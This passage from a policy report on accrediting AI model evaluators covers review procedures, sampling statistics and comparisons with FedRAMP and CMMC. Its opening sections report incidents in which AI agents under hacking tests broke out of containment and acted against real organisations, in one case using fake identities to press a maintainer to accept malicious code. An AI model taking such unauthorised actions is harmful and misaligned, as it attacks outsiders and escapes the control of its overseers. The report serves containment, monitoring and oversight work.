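UK AISI had a separate incident in July, after deliberately giving its agents internet access. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute wanted the agents to work under the same conditions as a human attacker. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent used fake identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, which the maintainer refused. UK AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough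 as models improved.

#### Who was watching

Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Its earliest incident dates from April, but Anthropic did not find any until late July. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

Irregular gives a reasonable explanation of why monitoring is difficult. A model in a hacking test is supposed to behave like a hacker, so ordinary security software constantly raises alarms. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. If one transcript in 10,000 contains a real attack, someone who reads 100 at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding it.

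If a test network should be sealed, a monitor can flag any traffic leaving it as a warning, without judging what the model is trying to do. UK AISI's general security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers within about three days of the first unauthorised action, even though it wasn't designed to watch the test.

The low rate of agent misbehaviour in Irregular's tests shouldn't reassure a reviewer much, because the rate depends heavily on the test. UK AISI used a different set-up and a task that some agents wrongly believed they could not solve within the rules, and its rate was about 8 per cent. An applicant therefore can't safely rely on another evaluator's figure.

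#### Who could stop the tests

People had the authority to stop the tests, but for months nobody had the information to use it. Once they knew, they acted quickly. UK AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found suspicious transcripts, and Irregular later paused the tests involving OpenAI's models.

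But Anthropic could stop only its own tests. It told Irregular on 27 July, four days after it found the first signs, and Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. If Irregular was still running the same exercises for other clients during those days, the same containment failure could have happened with their models. A contract should require each side to warn the other of a suspected containment failure within hours, without waiting for the investigation to finish.

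Google's model and one of Anthropic's stopped on their own when they identified their targets as real, although an older Anthropic model carried on. UK AISI rightly concludes that containment should not depend on the model behaving well.

#### How the companies divided responsibility

Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, and OpenAI blamed one in the testing environment. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, referred to changes that Google's partner had "now made to their testing processes". Anthropic accepted more of the blame, saying both sides had missed chances to prevent the incidents. It said it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which included checking its suppliers more rigorously.

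The companies also disagree about how far the problem went. Irregular traces all the public disclosures to one issue in a single test scenario, but Anthropic says each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, pointed out that Irregular's account covers only the clash of names, and quoted a critic who accused the firm of "wordplay". The two companies' accounts may be partly compatible, since one open connection could affect several scenarios. A reviewer would need a list of every scenario and every client that used the affected environment.

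### Checks that these cases support

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies expect AI agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. The agencies therefore advise a structured risk assessment before each run. They also advise organisations to bring in outside auditors, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

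The table separates what the companies and agencies have said from further requirements that an accrediting body could reasonably infer.

| Check | Support in the sources | Inference for accreditation |
|---|---|---|
| Named approval of each test environment | The US agencies say a run should start only if senior leaders accept the risk (The Vanguard USA); SC Media wants a record of who approved the settings | One person at the evaluator and one at the developer sign the same description; the approval lapses if the model or settings change |
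| Confirmation of the limits before a run | Anthropic says checking all routes to the internet would have helped; Irregular plans to recheck its environments before each run | Somebody who did not build the environment does the check |
| Live monitoring | UK AISI is introducing it; Anthropic is expanding its own | A person is on call for the whole run, including nights |
| Authority to stop | The US agencies want shutdown policies that also apply when monitoring fails (The Vanguard USA); OpenAI is reviewing its stop conditions | The person on watch can stop a run without asking a manager or the client, and has practised doing so |
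| Notification | OpenAI plans clearer procedures; the US agencies ask for voluntary reports of incidents and near-misses (The Vanguard USA) | Affected parties hear first, by a fixed deadline; the evaluator needs nobody's consent to warn them and also tells the accrediting body |
| Cover for damage | None of the accounts of the incidents deals with it; EU law already requires most notified bodies to carry liability insurance | A policy or reserve that expressly covers damage by an AI agent under test |

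The joint signature is probably the easiest of these measures. Both parties would sign a one-page description stating whether the model can reach the internet, which safeguards are off, which systems it may attack and who is monitoring the test. If Anthropic and Irregular had signed such a page, they might have found their misunderstanding before the test. Signing would not have revealed a setting that differed from the description, so someone also has to test the internet connection.

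Irregular has set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. This is a good step, but a reviewer should find out whether the team can block a run or only comment on it.

Notification needs a deadline because a break-in can stay dangerous until the victim knows. Anthropic had identified its first three incidents by Friday 24 July and contacted the affected organisations the following Monday. If a model had copied an organisation's passwords, the organisation would not have known to change them that weekend. A 24-hour limit seems achievable for a first warning, even if the full explanation takes weeks.

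Public disclosure can wait a little longer, but it shouldn't depend on the client. Irregular says it timed its account to follow its customers' statements, out of respect for their processes. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that a Google spokesperson said the company had notified authorities. Yet the public heard about the May incidents only in September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga objects that the US practices address organisations that train or test agents, but not the organisations those agents attack.

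### Paying for the damage

Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular all describe efforts to help the affected organisations, but none of their accounts mentions compensation or insurance. A small company with a damaged database might have to work out whether to claim from the developer or the evaluator, and each could blame the other. The contract between the developer and the evaluator should state which of them pays first, and they can argue about their shares afterwards.

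A reviewer who asks for an insurance certificate should also read the policy's exclusions. A policy may cover bad professional advice but not a break-in by an AI agent, and some insurers want to exclude AI risks entirely. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether to approve insurers' pending requests for such exclusions. Until they do, some evaluators may have to rely on a cash reserve or a developer's written promise to cover losses.

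Legal immunity would not solve this problem. The immunity in the FRONTIER Act bill covers only catastrophic risks, which probably would not include an ordinary break-in during a test. Brundage and colleagues propose narrower *safe harbors*, legal protections for good-faith auditing that apply only to auditors who follow established good practice. An evaluator that skipped the check on its internet connection would presumably lose this protection, so it would have a strong reason to do the check, and a victim could seek damages from it if it didn't.

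### The cost to small and academic evaluators

These requirements are expensive. The sessions in Anthropic's incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, according to noze. Covering a 34-hour run in eight-hour shifts would take five people on call in turn, the entire staff of a five-person evaluator. A university laboratory may also be unable to vet its doctoral students as strictly as a developer would like, or to buy insurance for a risk that insurers barely understand. If the accrediting body made every applicant meet the highest standard, the work could go to a few large firms, some with close commercial ties to developers.

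Kalkar and colleagues recommend that protections be proportionate to the information assessed. For protecting outsiders, however, the danger of the test is a better guide than the sensitivity of the information or the size of the evaluator. A researcher who asks a public chatbot about housing benefits needs almost no containment. A three-person team that runs a hacking agent with its safeguards off needs as much containment as Irregular does, because the harm to outsiders doesn't depend on the evaluator's budget. A small evaluator can therefore have simpler paperwork, but it still needs containment as strong as a large evaluator would need for the same test.

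Sharing the expensive parts of secure testing would help small evaluators. They could work at a developer's offices, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for the most sensitive material, though the developer would then control access. Kalkar and colleagues cite the "data vaults" in the EU's Digital Services Act, which are controlled environments where outside researchers can study a company's data but face limits on copying and keeping it. In July 2026 NIST launched a testbed that evaluates models on hidden data, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The testbed is designed to protect test questions rather than people outside the test, but a public institute or group of universities could run a sealed hacking range on similar lines, with its own night staff and insurance.

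A shared range would also concentrate the risk. Irregular was in effect a shared facility for four of the largest developers, and its mistakes affected all of them. Public ownership would not guarantee safety, given what happened at UK AISI. The accrediting body would have to inspect the range at least as strictly as it inspects any evaluator. It could then accredit a small university team for dangerous tests on the condition that the team runs them only at the range.

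## How reviewers gather evidence and decide

Accrediting bodies in other fields review applicants in a fairly standard order. UKAS's *General Principles for the Assessment of Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2021) describes the steps that Britain's national accreditation body follows for laboratories, inspectors and certifiers. After receiving an application, reviewers read documents, hold interviews, examine past work and watch the applicant do a job, which is called a *witnessed evaluation*. They then make a decision and follow it with regular checks. The later steps cost more, but each can expose problems that the earlier ones miss.

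Larkfield, an invented applicant, illustrates how this might work in AI. It has 30 staff and sound methods, and has completed 40 evaluations over three years. Some tested how well models can hack, and others tested whether users can break a model's safeguards. Larkfield wants accreditation for both kinds of evaluation.

### Application and scope

UKAS asks a new applicant for proof of its legal status, a description of its management system, technical documents and a signed agreement that gives reviewers access to staff, sites and records. An AI evaluator should also report its income from each client and list every evaluation it has started, including any that a client cancelled or never let it publish.

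Nobody has checked the applicant's statements yet, but the applicant is now committed to them, and later evidence can contradict them. UKAS rejects an application if it discovers that the applicant deliberately gave false information or hid something. ANAB, an American accrediting body, describes a similar policy in *Termination or Withdrawal Due to Fraud, Concealment, False Information*.

The scope of the application determines who should be on the review team. UKAS tells the applicant the reviewers' names and affiliations and allows 10 working days for objections, though it can keep a reviewer if the objection is unreasonable. Many people qualified to review AI evaluators will have worked for a developer or a rival evaluator, so some objections will be justified.

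Larkfield's figures show that one developer provides 60 per cent of its income. The reviewers therefore know whose contract to read first.

### Documents

A document check shows which rules the evaluator has written and what powers it has given to others. Larkfield promises on its website to publish its findings, but its contract with its largest client forbids it to publish any result without the client's written consent. Its security procedure requires "approval" of each test environment but does not name an approver.

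This step is useful only if reviewers ask for documentary proof. The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme relies on outside assessors to check defence contractors' computer security, and a nonprofit called the Cyber AB authorises those assessors. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) examined the files on 11 of the 48 organisations authorised by September 2023. The Cyber AB had no signed agreement or code of conduct on file for two of the 11, and had not verified that the quality control leads at four of the 11 held the required certificates.

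To confirm that an applicant employed its key people, the Cyber AB asked for their business email addresses and checked that the format matched the company's. The DoD Inspector General pointed out that an address can keep working after its owner leaves and does not show what job the person does. Reviewers of an AI evaluator should ask for the employment contract of whoever signs its reports.

### Interviews

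Interviews show whether staff know the rules and what they do when no rule applies. The reviewers ask three Larkfield engineers separately who approves a test environment. One says the head of engineering, another says the client, and the third says whoever built the environment. These answers make it unlikely that the gap in the procedure was a drafting mistake.

People also mention things that nobody wrote down. For example, a tester might say that her team stopped proposing difficult safeguard tests to its largest client after that client blocked a report. Reviewers could not have learned this from contracts or policies, because tests that were never proposed leave no files. She might also tell the reviewers which report was blocked, so they can look for it.

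She might not have said so in front of a colleague. UKAS wants a member of the applicant's staff to accompany each reviewer where practicable, which makes sense in a laboratory with dangerous equipment. But reviewers of an AI evaluator need to hold some interviews in private and choose whom they interview.

### Sampling past work

Interviews depend on memory and honesty, whereas a complete file lets a reviewer trace what happened on a real job. Reading all 40 of Larkfield's files would take too long, so the reviewers take a sample. If 4 of the 40 have serious flaws, the chance that 10 files picked at random include none of them is:

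*36/40 × 35/39 × 34/38 × … × 27/31 ≈ 0.30*

The reviewers therefore have about a 70 per cent chance of picking at least one flawed file. They would need to pick 17 files to raise this to about 90 per cent.

| Files picked at random from 40 | Chance of including at least one of 4 flawed files |
|---|---|
| 5 | 43% |
| 10 | 70% |
| 17 | 90% |
| 21 | 96% |

These figures hold only if reviewers recognise every serious flaw they see. If they recognised each flawed file only half the time, a sample of 10 would give about a 42 per cent chance of finding a problem. A specialist who reads 10 files carefully may therefore be more useful than a generalist who skims 17.

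A clean sample also does not rule out flaws in the other files. If nine of the 40 files were flawed, reviewers would still draw 10 clean ones about 5 per cent of the time. UKAS's reviewers tell applicants at the closing meeting that they may have missed problems.

Random samples are especially likely to miss a single event. If a client blocked only one report in three years, a sample of 10 has a 25 per cent chance of including it. Reviewers therefore add files that look risky, such as those on work for the largest client, jobs that ended early, reports that were late or needed correcting, and tests run with a model's safeguards off.

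Suppose reviewers choose five risky files and then pick 10 at random from the other 35. If any of the four flawed files is among the risky five, they are certain to read it. If none is, they still have a 76 per cent chance of finding a flawed file, compared with 86 per cent for 15 files picked entirely at random. That difference is small enough to justify using what they already know. They should report the two groups separately, because the files chosen as risky can't be used to estimate how common flaws are.

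The reviewers have to pick the files themselves and compare the applicant's list of jobs with its invoices. Otherwise, the applicant could leave its worst job off the list, and the reviewers would miss it however many files they sampled.

At Larkfield, the five risky files include the report that the tester described. It found serious weaknesses in the largest client's safeguards, and the client refused consent to publish it. Nobody had altered the result. In the 10 random files, the reviewers can trace every score to the raw data, but two files have no log of departures from the test plan. None of the 15 files records who approved the test environment.

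### Watching an evaluation

Staff write files after making their decisions, and they may leave out a mistake that caused no harm. A witnessed evaluation lets reviewers see such mistakes as they happen. UAF's *Accreditation Requirements for IB*, an accrediting body's rules for inspection bodies, requires the reviewer to determine whether the inspector is competent, follows the procedures, keeps proper records and reports the findings truthfully.

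If an AI test runs for 34 hours, the reviewers can attend the set-up, the first few hours, the scoring and the internal review instead of watching all of it. At Larkfield, they see an engineer open an internet connection to download software, then start the run with the connection still open. A colleague notices 20 minutes later and closes it. The model has not used the connection, and neither engineer records the mistake.

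Under UAF's rules, the reviewer observes without influencing the outcome. AI evaluation needs an exception for dangerous situations. If the colleague had not noticed the open connection, the reviewer should have spoken up at once, even though that would have spoiled the observation.

People usually take more care when somebody is watching, so a good performance under observation is weaker evidence than a bad one. Developers may also refuse to let an outsider watch a test of an unreleased model. UKAS prefers to watch live work but can accept a demonstration. For Larkfield, this could be the same test on a public model. If an applicant cannot legally do the work before accreditation, UKAS uses other techniques first and may need to watch the first job after accreditation.

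### Grading the findings

UKAS sorts findings into "mandatory", for clear failures to meet a requirement, and "recommended", for possible improvements. Many schemes divide the mandatory ones into major and minor nonconformities. Reviewers of AI evaluators could sensibly grade a failure as major if a necessary control is missing, or if the failure could change one of the evaluator's findings, keep it from readers or harm an outsider. A lapse in a control that generally works would be minor, though several lapses with the same cause could together be major.

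If reviewers can't grade failures by severity, they may be tempted to overlook small ones. Before the Cyber AB can authorise a CMMC assessor, Pentagon staff check the assessor's own systems against 110 security requirements, and the assessor fails if even one is "not met". The DoD Inspector General watched three of these checks and concluded that two of the applicants should have failed because of their rules on unused accounts. One, a two-person company, had set no time limit for closing such accounts, but Pentagon staff passed it because they thought it met the intent of the requirement. If they could have recorded a minor nonconformity, they could have asked for a written time limit without failing the company.

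Larkfield's reviewers record no nonconformity in its methods. They grade the other findings as follows:

| Finding | Grade | Correction that would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| The largest client can block publication and has done so | Major | A new clause that allows only factual corrections and narrow redactions; the same clause in Larkfield's standard contract; a search of its other contracts for similar terms |
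| Nobody in particular approves test environments | Major | A named approver and deputy; a signed description of each environment; a connection check by someone who did not build it; a second witnessed test |
| One client provides 60 per cent of income, with no safeguard | Major | An outside expert who reads reports on that client before release; a plan for surviving the loss of the client; yearly income figures for the accrediting body |
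| Two random files have no log of departures | Minor | Logs reconstructed from saved messages and code; a check of other files by the same team |

The third grade is debatable. Having a dominant client is not in itself a breach in a field with so few clients, but this client's share is four times the 15 per cent trigger in the accountants' ethics code, and Larkfield has done nothing to limit the client's influence. The correction addresses that failure but does not reduce Larkfield's dependence on the client.

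The reviewers need to see the new procedure work in practice, not just read an added line that fixes the missing approver, because Larkfield's staff already interpret an existing written procedure in three different ways.

### Correction

The applicant should design its own corrections. UKAS can discuss them but, like a certifier, may not act as a consultant. A new applicant has up to three months to identify the cause of each failure, find out how far it extends and send evidence that the correction works.

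This step shows whether the evaluator can learn from a failure. Larkfield finds that its chief executive signed the largest client's contract without showing it to the research director. It now requires the research director to approve the publication terms of every contract, because if it changed only the clause, the next contract could contain the same one.

### The decision

The reviewers recommend an outcome, but somebody else should decide, as with certificates, because a fresh reader may notice something the reviewers missed. UKAS gives the decision to an employee who took no part in the assessment. A2LA, an American accrediting body, uses a council of impartial people qualified to judge the findings.

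UKAS decides in two stages. While the applicant works on its corrections, the decision-maker checks whether the review was thorough and whether the planned corrections look adequate. The final decision comes after the reviewers have accepted the evidence. The early check saves time and lets the decision-maker ask for more work before the team moves on to another applicant.

In Larkfield's case, the decision-maker notices that 13 of the 15 files concerned hacking and only two concerned safeguards. She asks the reviewers to read four more safeguard files, and they find no new problems.

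Three months later, the reviewers have watched a second test with proper approval, and an outside expert has started reading the reports on the largest client. That client accepts the new publication clause for hacking tests but refuses to change its separate agreement on safeguard tests, which runs for another year.

Larkfield therefore receives accreditation for hacking tests, and the accrediting body defers its decision on safeguard tests until the old agreement ends or the client changes its mind. UKAS allows such a partial grant once the applicant has resolved every finding about its management system and about the work in the narrower scope.

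Refusing Larkfield any accreditation would punish it for a contract term it has tried to remove, and would give it less reason to keep its new controls. The decision is still open to reasonable objection, because Larkfield gets most of its income from a client that has blocked a report. Readers who see the accreditation mark on a hacking report may also trust Larkfield's safeguard work, so the public entry should state that safeguard tests are outside the scope. Refusal would have been right if the files had shown Larkfield's managers softening a finding to please the client, because a new contract clause would not make those managers trustworthy.

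| Outcome | When it fits |
|---|---|
| **Grant** | The applicant meets the requirements for everything in its application |
| **Grant for a narrower scope** | It meets them for some kinds of work, and the remaining problems do not affect that work |
| **Defer** | The evidence is incomplete, or the applicant can fix the problem in a reasonable time |
| **Refuse** | The applicant cannot or will not fix a major problem, or it deceived the reviewers |
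| **Suspend** | An accredited evaluator has a serious problem that it can probably fix |
| **Withdraw** | An accredited evaluator has failed to fix a serious problem, or has committed fraud |

### Surveillance, suspension and withdrawal

Surveillance can show whether corrections last and what has changed since the review. PUBLIC's *Ofcom Tech Accreditation Landscape* (2023), a desk study of 11 schemes for Britain's communications regulator, found that most require periodic renewal. UKAS usually makes its first check about six months after accreditation, then checks every year and carries out a full reassessment in the fourth year. It can also visit unannounced, for example after a complaint or a whistleblower's tip.

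Four years between full reassessments is too long for frontier AI evaluators, whose clients, staff and tests could all change within a year. A full reassessment every two years would be more suitable, with a check every six months for evaluators that run dangerous tests. Evaluators should also report major changes as they happen. At Larkfield's first check, the reviewers would read every contract it had signed since accreditation, recalculate the largest client's share of income and inspect the approval page for whatever test was running that day.

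Suppose the reviewers find that a new sales director has signed a contract with another veto clause. If Larkfield admits the mistake, the accrediting body could suspend accreditation for work under that contract until the client agrees to change it. UKAS can suspend part of an accreditation, normally for no more than three months. If Larkfield hid the contract from the reviewers, the body should withdraw the accreditation. UKAS reverses a withdrawal only if the organisation wins an appeal, though the organisation can apply again.

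Either measure can affect people who relied on earlier work. UKAS requires the organisation to tell its customers, lists it publicly as under sanction, and may order it to recall reports it issued as accredited. A developer may already have relied on a Larkfield report to release a model, so the accrediting body should say publicly which reports it no longer supports.

### Applicants with no past files

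A new evaluator can have excellent staff but no past evaluation files for reviewers to sample. Reviewers can still test it. When A2LA launched its cybersecurity programme, it required each applicant to have a team of three to five people pass exercises on a simulated network before continuing. An AI accrediting body could give a new applicant a public model and ask for a complete evaluation, from test plan to signed report. This would produce a first file and show how the team works.

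No exercise can show what the evaluator does when an important client dislikes a finding. The accrediting body could ask for reports that the founders led at previous employers, but those would mostly reflect those employers' rules. A time-limited provisional accreditation is therefore better than a full one. It would cover a narrow scope, and reviewers would watch the first paid evaluation and read all of the first five files instead of a sample.

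The two main US systems for cybersecurity assessors treat newcomers differently. According to A2LA, an organisation must spend at least a year in A2LA's inspection programme before FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, will consider it. CMMC lets assessors start work once they are authorised, and they then have 27 months to comply with ISO/IEC 17020, the inspection standard. FedRAMP's waiting period protects customers but keeps out organisations that can't afford a year without their main source of income. CMMC's approach increases the supply of assessors quickly, but unproven assessors may do a lot of work before they meet the standard.

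### FedRAMP and CMMC compared

FedRAMP (2026) issued new rules for its assessors in June. The CMMC requirements are in two sections of the US Code of Federal Regulations, *CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations (C3PAOs)* and *Accreditation Body*.

| | FedRAMP | CMMC |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A2LA accredits the assessor and makes a recommendation; FedRAMP decides | The Cyber AB, after Pentagon checks on foreign ties and security |
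| Foreign ownership or influence | Yearly report; 48 hours to report a change in ownership or control | Review before authorisation; 15 business days to report a change |
| Advice to clients | No assessment of a cloud service within two years of advising on it | No part in assessing an organisation within three years of helping it prepare |
| People | Qualified staff in every required role | Government background investigation; a quality reviewer from outside the assessment team |
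| Records | Assessors must protect evidence from tampering and record who handled it | Assessors keep records for six years, including a list of consulting clients |
| Duration | Yearly check; full reassessment at least every two years | New security assessment every three years; no fixed expiry date in the two sections |
| Loss of status | Removal if A2LA accreditation lapses; permanent ban after two revocations | Loss after a disqualifying finding on foreign ownership; a breach of the agreement or code can also end it |

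FedRAMP checks its assessors more often and sets a firmer deadline for fixing problems. An assessor has 75 days to correct what A2LA finds. If the assessor takes longer, FedRAMP marks it as "In Remediation" in the public directory and demands a plan, so customers can see that something is wrong before the assessor loses its status. MeriTalk's *A2LA Updates FedRAMP Requirements Policy* reports that A2LA also required assessors that use their own tools to document how they remain impartial. AI evaluators should have to do this too, because they often build their own test software and some may sell it to the developers they assess.

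CMMC is stricter than FedRAMP about people and past advice. It requires a three-year gap between advising an organisation and assessing it, whereas FedRAMP's two-year gap applies only to a particular cloud service. A FedRAMP assessor could apparently advise a company on one service and assess another in the same year. AI accreditation should follow CMMC here, because a developer's models usually share the same staff, safeguards and safety framework. CMMC assessors also need three insurance policies of at least $1 million each, according to The Cyber AB's *CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organization*.

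CMMC's weakness was its follow-up of authorised assessors. The DoD Inspector General found that the three-yearly reassessment covered an assessor's computer security but not the other conditions for authorisation. An assessor could have run into financial trouble, changed its insurance or lost its qualified staff without the reassessment detecting it. The Pentagon replied that renewal would follow the same process as the first authorisation, and planned to change the Cyber AB's contract so that assessors would have to report such changes promptly.

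The Cyber AB authorised assessors before it had to meet the international standard for accrediting bodies. A new accrediting body for AI evaluators would probably start in the same position. It should have an outsider check a sample of its files in the first year, because most of the failures in the 11 CMMC files were the Cyber AB's own.

Neither FedRAMP's rules nor the two CMMC sections limit how much of an assessor's income can come from one client. The lack of a limit matters less in a market with many cloud companies and defence contractors than it does for Larkfield. Neither system gives assessors a right to publish, because the results go to the government. An AI accrediting body that copied either system would need to add rules on client income and publication.

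FedRAMP requires assessors to complete at least two assessments every two years to keep their status, which stops them from keeping a title for work they no longer do. Copying this rule unchanged for AI accreditation could do harm because there are only a handful of frontier developers, and one could put an evaluator's accreditation at risk by not hiring it. An AI accrediting body could avoid this by counting proficiency tests and evaluations of public models towards the minimum.

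## Making reviews transparent and consistent

Another team of reviewers might have refused Larkfield, or might never have heard about the blocked report. Such differences have occurred in the CMMC programme, where Pentagon staff passed a two-person company that the DoD Inspector General thought should have failed. If the result depends on who does the review, clients learn little from accreditation, and a rejected evaluator can fairly complain.

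### Getting reviewers to look for the same things

Many disagreements between reviewers start with loosely worded criteria. If a criterion requires that an evaluator "manages conflicts of interest appropriately", one reviewer will read the policy and another will ask for a list of shareholdings. A better criterion specifies what both should look for.

| Loose wording | Wording that sends reviewers to the same evidence |
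|---|---|
| The evaluator manages conflicts of interest | In each sampled file, every team member signed a declaration of interests before work began |
| The evaluator controls its reports | No current contract lets a client, owner or funder forbid publication of a finding; reviewers read the contracts of the three largest clients and five others picked at random |
| Test environments are safe | A named person approved each environment in writing before the run, and somebody who did not build it checked its connections |

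An applicant can follow the wording of a specific rule and miss its purpose. PUBLIC advised Ofcom to prefer principles to prescriptive rules where possible, because new technologies change quickly. But it also found that people trust third-party accreditation partly because its procedures are rigorous and inflexible. An accrediting body can print the purpose beside each rule and let reviewers record that an applicant has not met that purpose, provided they explain why in writing and a second person agrees.

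Reviewers can still grade the same evidence differently. Worked examples help most when they show cases close to a boundary, such as these variations on a contract that lets the developer comment on a draft:

- The developer has 10 days to comment and the evaluator decides what to change. There is no finding.
- In one file, the evaluator waited 25 days for comments. This is minor, because readers still got the full result.
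- The evaluator waited 25 days and the developer released the model in the meantime. This is major, because people started using the model before they could read the result.
- The developer can forbid publication but never has. This is also major, because testers who know about the clause may avoid awkward findings.

The consequences of each grade should be fixed too. For checks on an evaluator's past work, Kalkar and colleagues propose three outcomes: accepted, accepted with corrections, and materially deficient. The evaluator would get a deadline to correct a minor problem. If a conclusion was unsupported, it would have to pay for a new analysis or more tests. Serious or repeated problems would bar it from taking new assignments.

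Training works best when one group is responsible for it. Under the rules of APAC, the Asia-Pacific association of accrediting bodies, a single committee selects, trains, qualifies and monitors the people who inspect those bodies (APAC, 2026). An AI accrediting body could have each new reviewer grade several old files without seeing the agreed grades, then work beside an experienced colleague on two reviews. Experienced reviewers should repeat the grading exercise every year because their grading habits change over time.

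Two reviewers can assess the same applicant independently to check whether the training has worked. If they use the same files and interview notes, this tests only whether their grades agree. To test whether they would look for the same evidence, each has to choose files and interview staff separately, which nearly doubles the cost and annoys the applicant. A sensible compromise would be to have a second reviewer grade one application in five from the same evidence and repeat the whole review only occasionally.

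A central panel that decides every application can notice if it decided a similar case differently last year. APAC instead forms a review panel for each evaluation report it wants to examine. A standing panel would probably be more consistent because its members remember earlier cases, but it should also keep an index of those cases for future members. However, the panel sees only what reviewers wrote down, and if it misreads a criterion, it will repeat the mistake with every applicant.

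### Measuring agreement

Suppose two reviewers independently grade an applicant on 50 requirements.

| | Second reviewer passes | Second reviewer fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer passes** | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| **First reviewer fails** | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| **Total** | 38 | 12 | 50 |

They agree on 42 of the 50, or 84 per cent. But both reviewers pass most things, so they would often agree even if they graded at random. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

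*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

1. Observed agreement is (35 + 7) ÷ 50 = 0.84.
2. The first reviewer passes 40 of 50 requirements and the second passes 38, so the chance that both pass one at random is 0.80 × 0.76 = 0.608.
3. The chance that both fail one at random is 0.20 × 0.24 = 0.048.
4. Chance agreement is 0.608 + 0.048 = 0.656.
5. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.656) ÷ (1 − 0.656) = 0.184 ÷ 0.344, or about 0.53.

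A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These reviewers achieved a little over half of the agreement available beyond chance. Of the 15 requirements on which at least one reviewer failed the applicant, they agreed on only seven.

In the eight disagreements, one reviewer gave the failing mark five times and the other three times, so neither is much stricter than the other. The accrediting body should look at which requirements they disagreed on. If six of the eight disagreements concern records, it probably needs to rewrite the criteria on records. Retraining would make more sense if one reviewer had given the failing mark all eight times.

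With 50 requirements, the usual approximation gives a 95 per cent range for kappa of about 0.24 to 0.83, and the real uncertainty is larger because requirements within one application are related. Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when failures are rare. If two reviewers both passed the same 46 requirements and each failed a different two, they would agree on 92 per cent of the requirements, yet kappa would be slightly below zero. An accrediting body should therefore combine results from several applicants and always publish the counts beside the kappa. For findings graded as major, minor or none, a weighted kappa treats a disagreement between major and none as worse than one between minor and none.

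Reviewers who often agree can still be wrong, because two people with the same trainer may overlook the same veto clause. The accrediting body can check for shared mistakes by giving reviewers a prepared file with known faults, as in the proficiency tests for evaluators.

### Who checks the accrediting body

ISO/IEC 17011 is the standard for accrediting bodies themselves. According to ANSI, its subjects include legal status, impartiality, financing, staff competence, decisions, complaints and appeals. An accrediting body therefore has to answer many of the questions it asks applicants.

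Accrediting bodies check one another's compliance through *peer evaluation*. A team from other bodies examines how an accrediting body works and grades its findings much as reviewers do. Bodies that pass can join a recognition agreement, whose members accept one another's accreditations. UKAS says that other signatories accept reports issued under its accreditation as technically equivalent to their own.

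Two organisations used to run the worldwide agreements, ILAC for laboratories and inspectors and IAF for certifiers. On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) replaced both, according to NATA's *Communication to Regulators about Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026). The system now has three levels:

- **National accrediting bodies**, such as UKAS, assess laboratories, inspectors and certifiers.
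- **Six regional groups**, including APAC and a European one, organise peer evaluations of the national bodies.
- **Global ACI** runs a single worldwide recognition agreement and checks the regional groups. The European group undergoes a peer evaluation every four years, according to European Accreditation, which counts 126 accrediting bodies among Global ACI's full members.

Global ACI has technical committees for laboratories, inspection, and certification and verification, according to UKAS's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI*. Another committee handles questions about ISO/IEC 17011. Applicants will still come across the old names, IAF and ILAC, because APAC's April 2026 rules refer peer evaluators to a joint IAF and ILAC document.

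Peer evaluation could partly help AI accreditation. An accrediting body that assesses AI evaluators as testing laboratories under ISO/IEC 17025 would fit into the system, but one that used only AEF-1 or a state's own criteria probably would not, since the agreement covers established kinds of work such as testing, inspection and certification. The visiting team might also lack anyone who could tell whether a reviewer had missed a badly sealed test network, and peers may be lenient with a body that could inspect them in a few years. An AI accrediting body should therefore ask for a team that includes a specialist and someone who works outside accreditation.

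### Rival accrediting bodies

An evaluator that can choose its accrediting body may pick the most lenient, as banks did with credit rating agencies, especially if clients see all accreditation marks as equally official. Shea Brown of BABL AI told Fathom that clients cannot really tell which AI assurance firms are legitimate, and they would presumably find it even harder to compare the bodies that accredit those firms.

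Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN told Fathom that accreditors are needed above audit firms because people will always doubt impartiality in a "pay-for-play business". But an accrediting body funded by applicants' fees raises the same doubt, because it loses income to its rivals if it refuses too many evaluators.

A single accrediting body would remove that temptation. A 2008 EU regulation requires each member state to have one national accreditation body and bars these bodies from competing with one another. The United States has several, including A2LA and ANAB. But competition has advantages in a field this young. Rival bodies may charge less and work faster, or know more about a subject such as biology, and an evaluator that one body treats unfairly can apply to another. A single body with bad criteria would impose them on every evaluator.

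Rival accreditation bodies for AI evaluators seem acceptable if they cannot compete on leniency. They would need common minimum criteria, and every applicant should have to declare all its earlier applications, refusals and withdrawals. The bodies should also tell one another about fraud and major nonconformities.

To compare how strict two accreditation bodies are, a regulator could give both the same 20 anonymised files, measure how well their grades agree using kappa, and count the known faults that each missed. Refusal rates are a poor test of leniency because a body that refuses 5 per cent of applicants may simply attract better ones than a body that refuses 30 per cent.

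### What to publish

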